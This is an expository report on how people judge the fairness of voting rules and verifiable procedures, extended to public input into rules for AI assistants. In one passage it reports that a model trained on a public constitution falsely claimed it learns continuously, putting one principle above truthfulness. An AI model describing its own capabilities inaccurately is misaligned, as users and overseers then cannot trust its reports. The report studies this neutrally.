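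People don't seem to want the same rule for every decision. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021), an overview of this research, describes a study in which people preferred different rules for important choices, such as cars and flats, than for restaurants and films. Webb and colleagues' participants showed a similar change when the decision moved from optional courses to medical careers. An operator therefore can't assume that people who accept a voting rule for the assistant's tone of voice will accept it for medical advice.

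Reasons from another member of the group may also help. According to the same overview, groups were more satisfied with a decision when a member, usually the one who had set it up, wrote an explanation of it. This fits the story of the woman with a flight to catch, who persuaded others with her reason when she could not with her points. But people can be satisfied with a decision without seeing it as fair, and they may value a friend's explanation partly as a courtesy.

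In the user study for *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), participants separately rated whether a recommendation was fair to all members, whether the group would agree on it and whether the group would be satisfied with it. The paper reports an average for each statement. But all three statements are about the recommendation, so a rule's ratings mostly reflect what it recommended.

The study also tested a system in which a language model chooses the rule to suit each group. The system scores each of six rules five times for fairness, consensus and satisfaction, and averages the scores. A rule that picks a film three friends love and one hates could score well because the film seems satisfying, even if it is unfair to the fourth friend. Such a system might produce more popular recommendations, but people who lose out could no longer check the result against a rule they knew beforehand.

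In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Several projects can win, which allows more compromise than a vote with a single winner. Suppose a city can afford five of ten projects that all cost the same, and 60 voters support the five park projects while 40 support the five library projects. If the city funds the projects with the most votes, all the money goes to parks. A proportional rule would fund three park projects and two library projects, and the city could tell both sides that their share of the money matches their share of the votes.

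The snack experiment and the choices about university courses both suggest that people would find the proportional result fairer, since participants disliked uneven totals and wanted a minimum for everyone. However, most of those participants had little to lose from an equal split, whereas park supporters would give up two projects they could have had under the other rule. The people sharing the assistant could make a similar compromise only if it could follow different policies for different users.

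### Do people respond to the rule, its explanation or the winner?

How fair people think a decision is probably depends most on which option wins, then on whether they get an explanation of how the result came about, and least on the rule itself. In Esaiasson and colleagues' experiments, the outcome affected acceptance far more than the procedure did, but these compared methods such as referendums and expert decisions rather than different voting rules. The evidence on aggregation rules is less direct but suggests the same. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study accepted the rule until he saw the totals, and participants in Webb and colleagues' study chose their favourite algorithm based only on its results.

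A better experiment would hold the winner constant. With the votes on the assistant, each rule produces a different winner, so a researcher couldn't tell whether people disliked the rule or the policy. Suppose instead that 45 people rank the policies B, A, C, another 30 rank them A, B, C, and 25 rank them C, B, A. B wins under all three rules. It has the most first choices (45), beats A by 70 to 30 in the instant runoff after C is eliminated, and gets 145 Borda points against 105 for A and 50 for C. The researcher could tell some respondents that B had won by plurality and others that it had won by instant runoff or Borda, and give only half of each group an explanation.

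If people judge a rule mainly by who wins, asking them afterwards which rule was fairest would largely repeat the original vote. With the first set of rankings, A's 40 supporters would choose plurality, C's 35 would choose instant runoff and B's 25 would choose Borda. No rule would have a majority, and the group would need another rule to decide among them.

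## What makes people believe that the announced rule was the one applied?

A group that agrees on a voting rule still has to believe that the operator used it. In experiments, people responded better to a hearing when they expected the person in charge to be impartial, so reputation seems to matter. Researchers have also designed procedures that let people check a result themselves. Some work well as checks, but there is little evidence that people who can check a result believe it more.

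### Three different doubts

Suppose the operator of the shared AI assistant announces that policy B has won under Borda scoring. Someone who wanted policy A could have three different doubts:

- The rule is unfair, because it lets second places outweigh first places.
- The operator departed from the rule, for example by changing some of the votes.
- The operator saw the votes first and then chose Borda because it made B win.

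It is reasonable to suspect that the operator chose the rule after seeing the votes, because the same 100 rankings can make A, B or C win depending on the rule, which would let the operator decide the winner. A recount would not settle the matter, since the operator may have counted every vote correctly under a rule it chose to get that result.

| Feature | Doubt it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
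| Fixing the rule in advance | The operator chose the rule to suit the votes | The operator may have predicted the votes, or may not follow the rule |
| Publishing anonymised inputs | The operator miscounted | Some of the published votes may be false |
| Letting each person check their own result | The operator departed from the rule in that person's case | It may have departed from the rule in someone else's |
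| Public random draw | The operator picked the winners by hand | The operator may have rigged the list it draws from |
| Independent observers | The operator departed from the rule in ways no single participant could see | The observers may be careless or depend on the operator |
| A record of decisions against the operator's interest | The operator departs from the rule when it has something to gain | It may have more to gain this time |

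None of these features shows that the rule is fair. Publishing the votes can even increase doubts about its fairness, because A's supporters can then work out that A would have won under plurality. Observers may reassure few people even when they are useful. In the hiring experiment, job seekers valued an independent audit less than any other safeguard.

### Fixing all of the rule

An operator that wants to fix a rule in advance must publish every detail that could affect the result. Suppose a school has ten places and reserves five for local children. Twenty children apply, and their ranking by test score alternates between local children and children from elsewhere, starting with a local child.

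If the school fills the reserved places first, they go to the five highest-scoring local children. The five open places then go to children from elsewhere, who have better scores than the remaining local children, so five local children get in. If the school fills the open places first, three of them go to local children and the next five local children get the reserved places, so eight get in. The school keeps its promise to reserve five places either way, but it could have chosen the order after seeing the applicants.

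People who don't know that the order in which reserved and open places are filled matters will not ask about it. *Reversing Reserves* reports an experiment in which 1,013 members of a nationwide survey panel made decisions about imaginary school seats and work visas. Real cases had led the researchers to believe that misunderstanding of reserved places may be common and consequential.

Lotteries raise the same problem of timing. School systems that use lotteries to break ties typically don't tell students their lottery numbers until after they have listed their preferred schools. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) recommends telling them beforehand, because students who are allowed to list only a few schools can choose better if they know their chances. That argument is about uncertainty, not trust, but early disclosure would also stop an operator from adjusting the numbers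 after seeing the lists.

Committing to a voting rule early offers less protection when the assistant's operator already knows what people want. An operator with a good poll of the 100 people could still pick the winner by choosing Borda a month before the vote.

### How many voters have to check?

The operator could give each voter a secret code and publish all 100 rankings under the codes. Anyone could then redo the count, and each voter could look up her own ranking. But she couldn't tell whether the other rankings were genuine, so she would have to rely on other voters to check theirs.

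Under plurality, A beats C by 40 first choices to 35. A dishonest operator who moved three votes from A to C would make C win by 38 to 37. If each voter has a 10 per cent chance of checking, the probability that none of those three voters notices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance of checking, that probability falls to 12.5 per cent. Many more people therefore need to check a close result than a clear one.

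A voter who finds a mistake also needs proof of how she voted, but someone who bribes or threatens her could demand the same proof. Long rankings make bribery and threats easier to enforce even without a receipt. Ten policies can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so an employer could tell each worker to submit a specific, unusual ranking and then look for it in the published list.

### What one student can find out

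Many cities assign school places by deferred acceptance. Each student applies first to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-scoring applicants and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. A school can later drop a student it was keeping if a higher-scoring one applies. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

A computer usually assigns students to schools from the lists they submit, so a student sees only where she ended up. Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, separate two worries she may have: that the operator calculated her place wrongly, or that it never used the promised procedure. They show that the operator can address the first worry either by publishing each school's cut-off, the lowest score it accepts, or by asking students for one school at a time, so that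 they learn from each answer. To rule out a secret change of procedure, the operator needs to do both.

A small example shows why cut-offs are not enough. Ann and Ben are the only applicants to two schools, North and South, which have one place each. Ann prefers North and Ben prefers South. The schools weigh subjects differently, so Ann scores 80 at North and 90 at South, while Ben scores 90 at North and 80 at South. Under deferred acceptance, each applies to their preferred school and gets in because no one else applies there.

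Suppose the operator secretly lets the schools choose first instead. North takes Ben, South takes Ann, and the operator publishes a cut-off of 90 for both schools. Ann sees that her 80 was too low for North, and Ben sees the same for South. The cut-offs are accurate and both checks succeed, but each student got their second choice, whereas the announced rule would have given them their first.

Economists call a departure like this safe if each participant's own experience has an innocent explanation. Ann can assume that someone with a better score wanted North. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) reports that Akbarpour and Li applied this idea to auctions in 2020, calling an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot make more money through a safe departure. It also describes Grigoryan and Möller's measure of how many students would have to combine their information to detect a departure.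 Here the number is two, because Ann and Ben would discover the switch by comparing their lists.

It would be hard to get 200 strangers to compare lists, though two friends may well do so. The people who could expose a departure from the announced rule may also benefit from that departure. If a city publishes a cut-off of 600 metres for a daycare centre but quietly admits a family living 700 metres away, that family knows the city didn't apply the cut-off and has good reason not to tell anyone.

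Making a rule easier to check can make it worse in other ways. *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025) describes Chinese high schools that reserve places for students from particular middle schools. Policymakers there favour procedures that fill places in stages, because a student can compare her score with the cut-off at each stage. They accept that these procedures can be unfair and can reward students who apply strategically. A student might then be sure that the city followed its rule and still think the rule unfair.

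### A draw that people can watch

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lot, who discuss a policy and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people at random and select a panel from those who volunteer. The panel usually has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age and gender, so the organisers can't just draw names from a hat. Computer programs can make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow, but nobody can watch the programs do this.

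Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, wanted observers to be able to understand each volunteer's chance of being chosen and confirm that the draw followed it, without thinking hard about probability. In their method, a computer draws up 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas. The organisers number the panels 000 to 999, publish an anonymised list of each panel's members, and then draw the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines in public.

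A volunteer on 62 of the 1,000 panels can count them and confirm that she has a 6.2 per cent chance of being chosen. If the machines are fair, the organisers cannot add or remove her after publishing the list. A 2020 pilot in Michigan used much the same method.

The short list makes people's chances slightly less equal than the best program could make them. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a well-constructed list can keep the change in anyone's chance to at most the size of the panel divided by the number of panels on the list. For a panel of 40 and a list of 1,000, that limit is 4 percentage points. A list of 10,000 would reduce it to 0.4 points and require only one more ball.

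The loss was much smaller in practice. When the researchers tried the method on 11 real pools of volunteers from seven organisations, the smallest chance of selection fell by at most 0.21 percentage points in the best lists of 1,000 panels. A list of randomly generated panels needs to be longer. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), for a pool of 1,000 people, 10,000 such panels would keep everyone's chance within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one, with at most a 1 per cent risk of failure.

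But a fair draw can still produce a rigged result if the list was rigged beforehand. Suppose 300 men and 100 women volunteer for a panel of 20 men and 20 women. Each woman should then have a 20 per cent chance and each man about 6.7 per cent, so unequal chances don't prove favouritism. Quotas can even make a volunteer with a rare combination of characteristics nearly certain to get on the panel. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that onlookers could not distinguish such a person from a friend of the organisers whose name was on almost every list.

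Software for calculating the fairest chances is publicly available, so an independent observer with access to the quotas and the volunteers' details could run it and compare the results with the published list. Onlookers would have to trust the observer, but the volunteers' personal details would not have to be made public.

People who distrust the lottery machine could produce the random number together. *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1* (2021), a post on *Equality by Lot*, a blog about selection by lottery, explains how. Two people each choose a number from 1 to 5, and a fixed table converts each pair of numbers into one of five results. Whatever one person chooses, the other's five choices lead to five different results, so the result is random if either person chooses at random. The method also works for larger groups. Each participant needs to trust only herself, as long as nobody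 can see the other numbers before choosing.

### Does the operator's reputation matter?

Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, came closer to testing the value of a good record in two experiments, each with 128 students at a Swedish university. In the first, students imagined that they worked in a company's Blue department and wanted to lead a new project. A manager from the Red department would choose between them and a Red colleague. The researchers randomly varied whether the manager often or never favoured his own department, whether the candidates could argue their case, and who got the job.

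In the second experiment, students worked on a computer task and believed that a supervisor would award a bonus prize to them or to another worker. Each student learned that the supervisor and the other worker shared a style of thinking different from the student's own. In the impartial version, earlier participants with both styles had supposedly rated the supervisor as unbiased, while in the biased version only those who shared the supervisor's style had.

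The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7. Higher numbers mean more acceptance in the first experiment and a stronger intention to protest in the second.

| Reputation of the decision-maker | Acceptance without a say | Acceptance with a say | Protest without a say | Protest with a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 5.94 | 6.61 | 4.36 | 2.95 |
| Biased | 6.44 | 6.00 | 3.83 | 3.63 |

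Having a say increased acceptance and reduced the intention to protest only when the decision-maker had a reputation for impartiality. Neither difference in the row for biased decision-makers is statistically reliable. In the second experiment, students' satisfaction with how the supervisor had treated them seemed to explain the pattern, perhaps because they thought a biased supervisor would ignore what they said.

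A good reputation did not make up for refusing to hear people. Students' intention to protest was strongest when a supposedly impartial supervisor had refused to hear them. Listening also helped managers who were seen as biased. In the first experiment, students who had a say respected and trusted the manager about one point more, whatever the manager's reputation.

Reputation may also affect how people interpret losing. When the supervisor had a reputation for bias, the intention to protest was 4.09 among losers and 3.36 among winners. With an impartial supervisor, losers were no more inclined to protest than winners. The evidence for this effect of reputation is borderline, but the effect is plausible because someone who expects favouritism will see a loss as confirmation of it.

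These results conflict with the 2005 experiment on negative procedures, in which having a say made people less sensitive to open bias. The authority in that experiment expressed the bias directly, while Ståhl and colleagues described the authority's reputation. The two experiments also measured different reactions. Ståhl and colleagues studied only human authorities from another group. People might expect a program to have no group to favour, but they could still suspect the operator that chose it.

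An operator could build a similar record by publishing decisions that went against its own interest. For example, a company running the assistant could show that it had adopted policies users preferred even though they cost it money. In the second experiment, the strongest part of the impartial reputation was praise from the group with the most reason to complain. But the students relied on the researchers' account of this record, and a real operator could choose to publish only the decisions that make it look good.

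### Is a result that people can check more believable?

Research on whether people can check a decision has been separate from research on whether they believe it. In the summary of a talk about the school admissions research, Hakimov explains that the laboratory experiment tested whether students could use the feedback to verify their matches. The results strongly supported the proposed methods, but a student who can verify her match does not necessarily trust the people who run the system. Flanigan and colleagues measured how well short lists preserve people's chances, not whether a public draw convinces anyone. The Swedish students reported how they reacted to a reputation, but could not check the decision.

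People can also trust a procedure without checking it. The National Resident Matching Program assigns American medical graduates to hospital training posts. For *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) surveyed 1,714 medical students who had just used the programme, and 97.3 per cent trusted it to run its algorithm honestly.

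A useful experiment would have the operator follow the rule in half of the groups and secretly break it in the others. Only some participants would get a safeguard, such as cut-offs or a public draw, but all would estimate the chance that the operator had followed the rule. A good safeguard should raise that estimate when the operator followed the rule and lower it when the operator broke it. A safeguard that raised the estimate in both cases would reassure people without helping them detect a broken rule.

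### Why doubt can spoil the preferences themselves

Doubt about the operator can lead people to misstate what they want, so that even an honest count gives the wrong result. This is clearest in school admissions that use deferred acceptance, where a student can never do better by listing schools in a false order if the operator is honest. Under plurality, people may have good reason to misreport even with an honest operator. B's 25 supporters, for example, could stop A by voting for C.

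Boston used a different procedure until 2005. Each school permanently assigned places to students who had listed it first before considering those who had listed it second. A parent whose child was rejected by a popular first choice could find the second choice already full, so it was often safer to list the second choice first.

Suppose a city announces that it has switched to deferred acceptance, but a parent suspects that it still uses the old procedure, so she lists her second choice first. Her child gets a place there, even if her favourite school would have had room. An auditor would find that the city had followed the announced rule.

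People misreport their preferences even under procedures that reward honesty. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) found in an experiment that deferred acceptance did not make parents list schools truthfully, though it was the only procedure tested in which misreporting could never help them. Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave medical students a matching task with money at stake, using the same algorithm that had just assigned them to hospitals, and 23 per cent submitted an untruthful list.

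The direct evidence that distrust stops students from submitting the best list is weak. Students who trusted the matching programme were 5 percentage points more likely to submit it, but the margin of error runs from about 8 points less likely to 18 points more likely. Since 97.3 per cent trusted the programme, only about 46 students did not, which is too few for a precise comparison. The students also completed the task for researchers, so those who distrusted the programme may still have trusted the experiment.

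Distrust of others did not have the expected effect either. Most students (63.4 per cent) doubted that other students would submit truthful lists, but this doubt had no detectable effect on their own lists. Those who trusted hospitals to rank graduates fairly did 5 points worse.

Misunderstanding is a simpler explanation for much of the misreporting. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* reports that many people could learn how the procedure works and calculate its results without understanding that honesty was their best strategy. In *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, an analysis of a real match for degree programmes, just over 7 per cent of all applicants' lists contained an obvious misrepresentation, such as ranking a place without funding above the same place with funding. The researchers think most of these applicants misunderstood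 the rules. *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (2023) raises another possibility, that people care about more than the place they get. An applicant who hates rejection might leave an unlikely favourite off her list even though she understands the procedure.

If misunderstanding is the main cause, good advice should help, and it did in one laboratory experiment. In *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, Hermstrüwer (2019) told some participants that misreporting would never benefit them under deferred acceptance. About 30 per cent of the matches were stable without this advice, and all of them were stable with the advice alone. A match is stable when no student and school would both have preferred each other to the match they got. But participants did not rate the procedure as fairer than Boston's old one, and Hermstrüwer doubts that parents would trust such advice from a school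 district.

Parents would sometimes be right to doubt that the announced rule was the one applied. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), the residency match once told medical students that its algorithm made it best for them to report their true preferences. This was false, apparently by mistake, until economists helped to change the system. Before the change, a student who distrusted the advice could have done better than one who followed it.

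Researchers could separate distrust from misunderstanding by first confirming that participants know why reporting their true preferences is best under deferred acceptance. They could then tell a random half that the operator had secretly used another procedure in the past, and compare how many people in each half misreport.

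## Are rules for AI behaviour accepted more when the public helped to set them?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people how an AI model should behave, but neither has published a measure of whether participants or anyone else saw the resulting rules as more legitimate. In the most closely related experiments, Facebook users saw a jury of fellow users as less legitimate than a panel of experts, while people in Britain responded favourably to group statements that an AI system put together from their opinions.

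### One rule for millions of people

When a school refuses a child a tutor, her mother gets a decision about her daughter and can ask who got the place instead. By contrast, a company that decides how its AI assistant handles medical questions sets one policy for millions of users and doesn't notify them individually. A user who would have voted against the policy may only discover it when the assistant declines to discuss a dose with her. She has probably never read the company's rules, and she can't tell from one refusal whether they require it.

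Helping to set rules for AI behaviour may not make the public more likely to accept them, because AI models learn their behaviour in training and follow written rules imperfectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe the behaviour it wants up to three months ahead, so training can lag behind it. Training can also teach a model something the document forbids, and can't cover every situation users will create. A user who voted for a winning rule may therefore still get an assistant that breaks it.

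People who lose a vote about an AI model can sometimes escape the result. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can change, from defaults, which they can. Someone who dislikes the default tone, for example, can ask for another. But according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), public input is less likely to change a rule the higher it stands in this hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that nobody can opt out of. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since the hard rules mostly guard against catastrophic risks, physical harm and lawbreaking.

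### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules from the public (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They used Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model produces pairs of responses, judges which response in each pair better fits a principle, and learns from those judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of hired raters.

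The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add anything, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, offensive statements and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events, which left 275 statements.

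To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score of a statement s is the product of the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group agrees with it:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s).

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement would fail even though about 86 per cent of all participants support it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the formula is much stricter, because either group could block a statement by giving it less than 72.3 per cent support.

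The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution, not on public opinion. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because they thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to work well in training. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting 75 principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half.

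### What a consensus filter leaves out

Participants disagreed over whether the AI should prioritise the common good over individual rights, or personal responsibility and liberty over collective welfare. Neither statement got enough support in both groups, so the researchers left both out. This protects each group from a rule it dislikes, but a model still has to answer questions about taxes and vaccines. Its answers will then depend on what it learned elsewhere in training, which participants did not vote on.

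Participants also had no say in which principle should take priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. One of the public's principles favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", and several others require truthfulness. When the researchers asked the model trained on the public's principles whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was designed to learn continuously. A model trained on Anthropic's constitution explained that it couldn't learn after its initial training. The public's model had apparently followed the principle about learning at the expense of those about truthfulness.

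The two models differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how well such models follow specific principles.

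Huang and colleagues hoped that the process would help with legitimacy. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about principles for AI may still be happy with the results of a fair process. They also point to low polarisation in the votes. The median was 0.25 on an index that runs from 0, when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees, to 1, when votes split evenly. A statement that 85 per cent support and 10 per cent oppose would score 0.25. They suggest that such broad agreement makes it less likely that some groups will reject the rules.

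That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't survey anyone about it. Much of the agreement was also on statements that few people would oppose, and the researchers accept that people can share a principle but disagree about how to apply it. The instructions told participants that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, but the paper describes no commitment to use their constitution in a product. A participant who expected the lab to use it could feel worse treated than someone who was never asked, as in the frustration effect.

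### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

In a project published in August 2025, OpenAI asked people about examples instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. All could read English. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt without reading the Model Spec, explained their ranking, rated some criteria for a good response and could add their own.

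To test whether participants agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec.

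OpenAI then drafted changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to respond to an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed. However, the researcher-led method would not scale to a million participants, because a researcher can't read that many answers.

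Internal reviewers made the final decisions on the proposals. They adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI published its reasons for holding back in two areas, which were erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, according to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). OpenAI's general explanation was that participants judged single responses, without having to consider risks such as mass political persuasion, children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

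Most people get less explanation than this when a company ignores their opinion. But OpenAI could use the same argument against almost any proposal, because its study didn't ask participants to weigh those risks. It also didn't go back to participants to ask whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal and worries that a process with many automated steps may not provide enough of it, but reports no measure of it.

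### When one enthusiast counts as much as 16 people

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) returned to the criteria that OpenAI's participants had written and rated from −10 (the response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). Removing unusable criteria left about 15,000 for 986 prompts.

The researchers published two versions. The full one keeps criteria that conflict. In this version, a response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Each weight is the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. Only the participant who added a criterion could see it, so one person who rated her own criterion 10 gave it the same weight as 16 people whose ratings averaged 5.

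The core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted a response without moral or religious commentary, while others wanted one that explained the Islamic context. The core version's criteria are a neutral tone, factual and cited advantages, some mention of gender equality, and simple analogies, with the request for Islamic context left out. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

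Hitzig and colleagues then tested both versions on 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original study. Between two responses, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the order of about three-quarters of the pairs. A method can therefore represent a group fairly well and still disappoint a large share of its members. The test measured which responses people liked, not whether they would accept a rule based on the scores.

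### What outsiders can check

The table compares the two processes that produced actual rules or proposals for rules.

| Feature | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries |
| What they judged | General statements, including each other's | Four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Fixed aggregation rule | Partly: a formula ranked the statements, but researchers chose the cut-off and merged statements by hand | No: researchers and a model looked for patterns |
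| Last word | The research team | Internal reviewers |
| Reasons to losers | Examples of rejected statements, sorted into low overall agreement and lack of consensus between groups | Reasons for holding back in two areas |
| Appeal | None described | None described |
| Outside check | Anyone can recompute the scores from the published votes | Anyone can study the published responses, but not repeat the internal review |
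| Perceived legitimacy measured | No | No |

Anthropic's process was easier to check than OpenAI's until the model began training. Participants whose statements failed could look up the scores and confirm that they fell below the 0.723 cutoff. In OpenAI's project, participants could see that many people shared their view, but they had to trust the reviewers' judgment.

Neither process let participants confirm that a finished model followed the rules. OpenAI took a step towards this in March 2026, when it released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's claims as possible. Outsiders can use them to look for places where a model's behaviour differs from the document. But OpenAI wrote the scenarios, and a few examples per rule may miss the unusual conversations in which models are most likely to go wrong. OpenAI also says that people from across the company must still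 approve final changes to the Model Spec.

### Would people trust a jury of users?

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, came closer to measuring what Anthropic and OpenAI did not. They showed 93 American Facebook users four controversial posts each and told them whether Facebook had removed each post and who had decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw decisions attributed to all four. The researchers had invented the decisions and assigned them at random.

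Participants answered five questions, including whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether it should be the authority on such decisions. The researchers added up the answers into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. Its lead of 1.02 points over the contractor was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had expected juries to do best because juries are independent and democratic.

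Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. The score differed by about 7.4 points between people who strongly disagreed with what happened to the post and people who strongly agreed, roughly four times the largest gap between decision-makers. One of the five questions was about satisfaction with how the decision-maker had handled the post, which may have inflated this effect, but the other questions produced similar results. Expert panels also gained no more among people who disagreed with the decision than among those who agreed. Esaiasson and colleagues found much the same about people in Sweden who lost out from a decision.

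The jurors in the study applied Facebook's existing rules, so the results don't show that people want experts to write the rules for AI. Among people who trusted juries least, the most common complaint was that jurors would follow their own beliefs. That is a fault in someone applying a rule, but when a company consults people about what the rule should be, their beliefs are what it wants to learn. The participants also read only a short description of each decision-maker, and none of them had served on a jury.

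### When an AI writes the compromise

Members of the public can also help to write a rule by discussing it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political or social question. The system drafts a statement that the group might endorse, members criticise it, and the system revises it. The researchers trained the system to write statements that the group would approve of as much as possible.

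The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after this process, but sharing opinions alone did not have that effect. The statements also gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of reflecting only the majority's position. This may be the most useful finding for AI rules, because Anthropic's filter removed a contested statement completely, whereas the Habermas Machine kept some of the dissenters' views in the text.

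A system that aims for approval could succeed by being vague about the point in dispute. The ratings for informativeness count against this, though they don't rule it out. Participants could also endorse a statement without consequence, since they didn't have to live under a rule based on it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critical reply in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The group-value account holds that people value a hearing because somebody took an interest in them. If so, a statement from a machine might lose some of its appeal once it became official policy.

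Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite much speculation about AI mediation, researchers have done relatively little to test it. No survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare how people react to the same AI rule when the public, experts or a company set it.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would have to vary public input, the aggregation rule and outside checking separately, then measure acceptance among people whose preferred policy was not chosen. It could use the three policies on medical questions: full answers (A), general information (B) or no answer (C).

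Respondents would first rank the policies themselves. They would then read that 100 people had voted, with 60 ranking the policies A, B, C and 40 ranking them C, B, A. A wins by plurality with 60 first choices, and it wins under Borda scoring with 120 points against 100 for B and 80 for C. The researcher could therefore change the rule without changing the winner. Three features would vary at random:

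- The 100 voters are either a random sample of users or employees of the company.
- The company used either plurality or Borda, and had announced this before the vote.
- Tests show that the assistant follows the policy in 94 of 100 conversations, and either the company or an outside body ran them.

Both versions of the last feature give the same figure, so a difference in acceptance would come from who did the checking, not how well the assistant behaved. Another version could lower the figure to 70 to test whether people's confidence falls when it should.

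The respondents who matter most are those who ranked policy A last. They would say whether they accept the policy and, separately, whether the company was entitled to set it that way. They could also use the assistant for a week and be free to switch to one that follows policy C, since people may say they accept a rule and then avoid it.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because in the Swedish comparisons a better procedure raised acceptance by about 4 points out of 100 on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a researcher needs about 1,225 losers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. If two in five respondents rank A last, finding that many losers takes about 3,060 respondents. Testing whether outside checking makes public input more effective would take four times as many, assuming the interaction is also 4 points.

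The researcher could also hold a real vote and invite a random half of the respondents to take part. Among respondents whose preferred rule lost, the researcher could then compare those who had a say with those who only heard that others had one.
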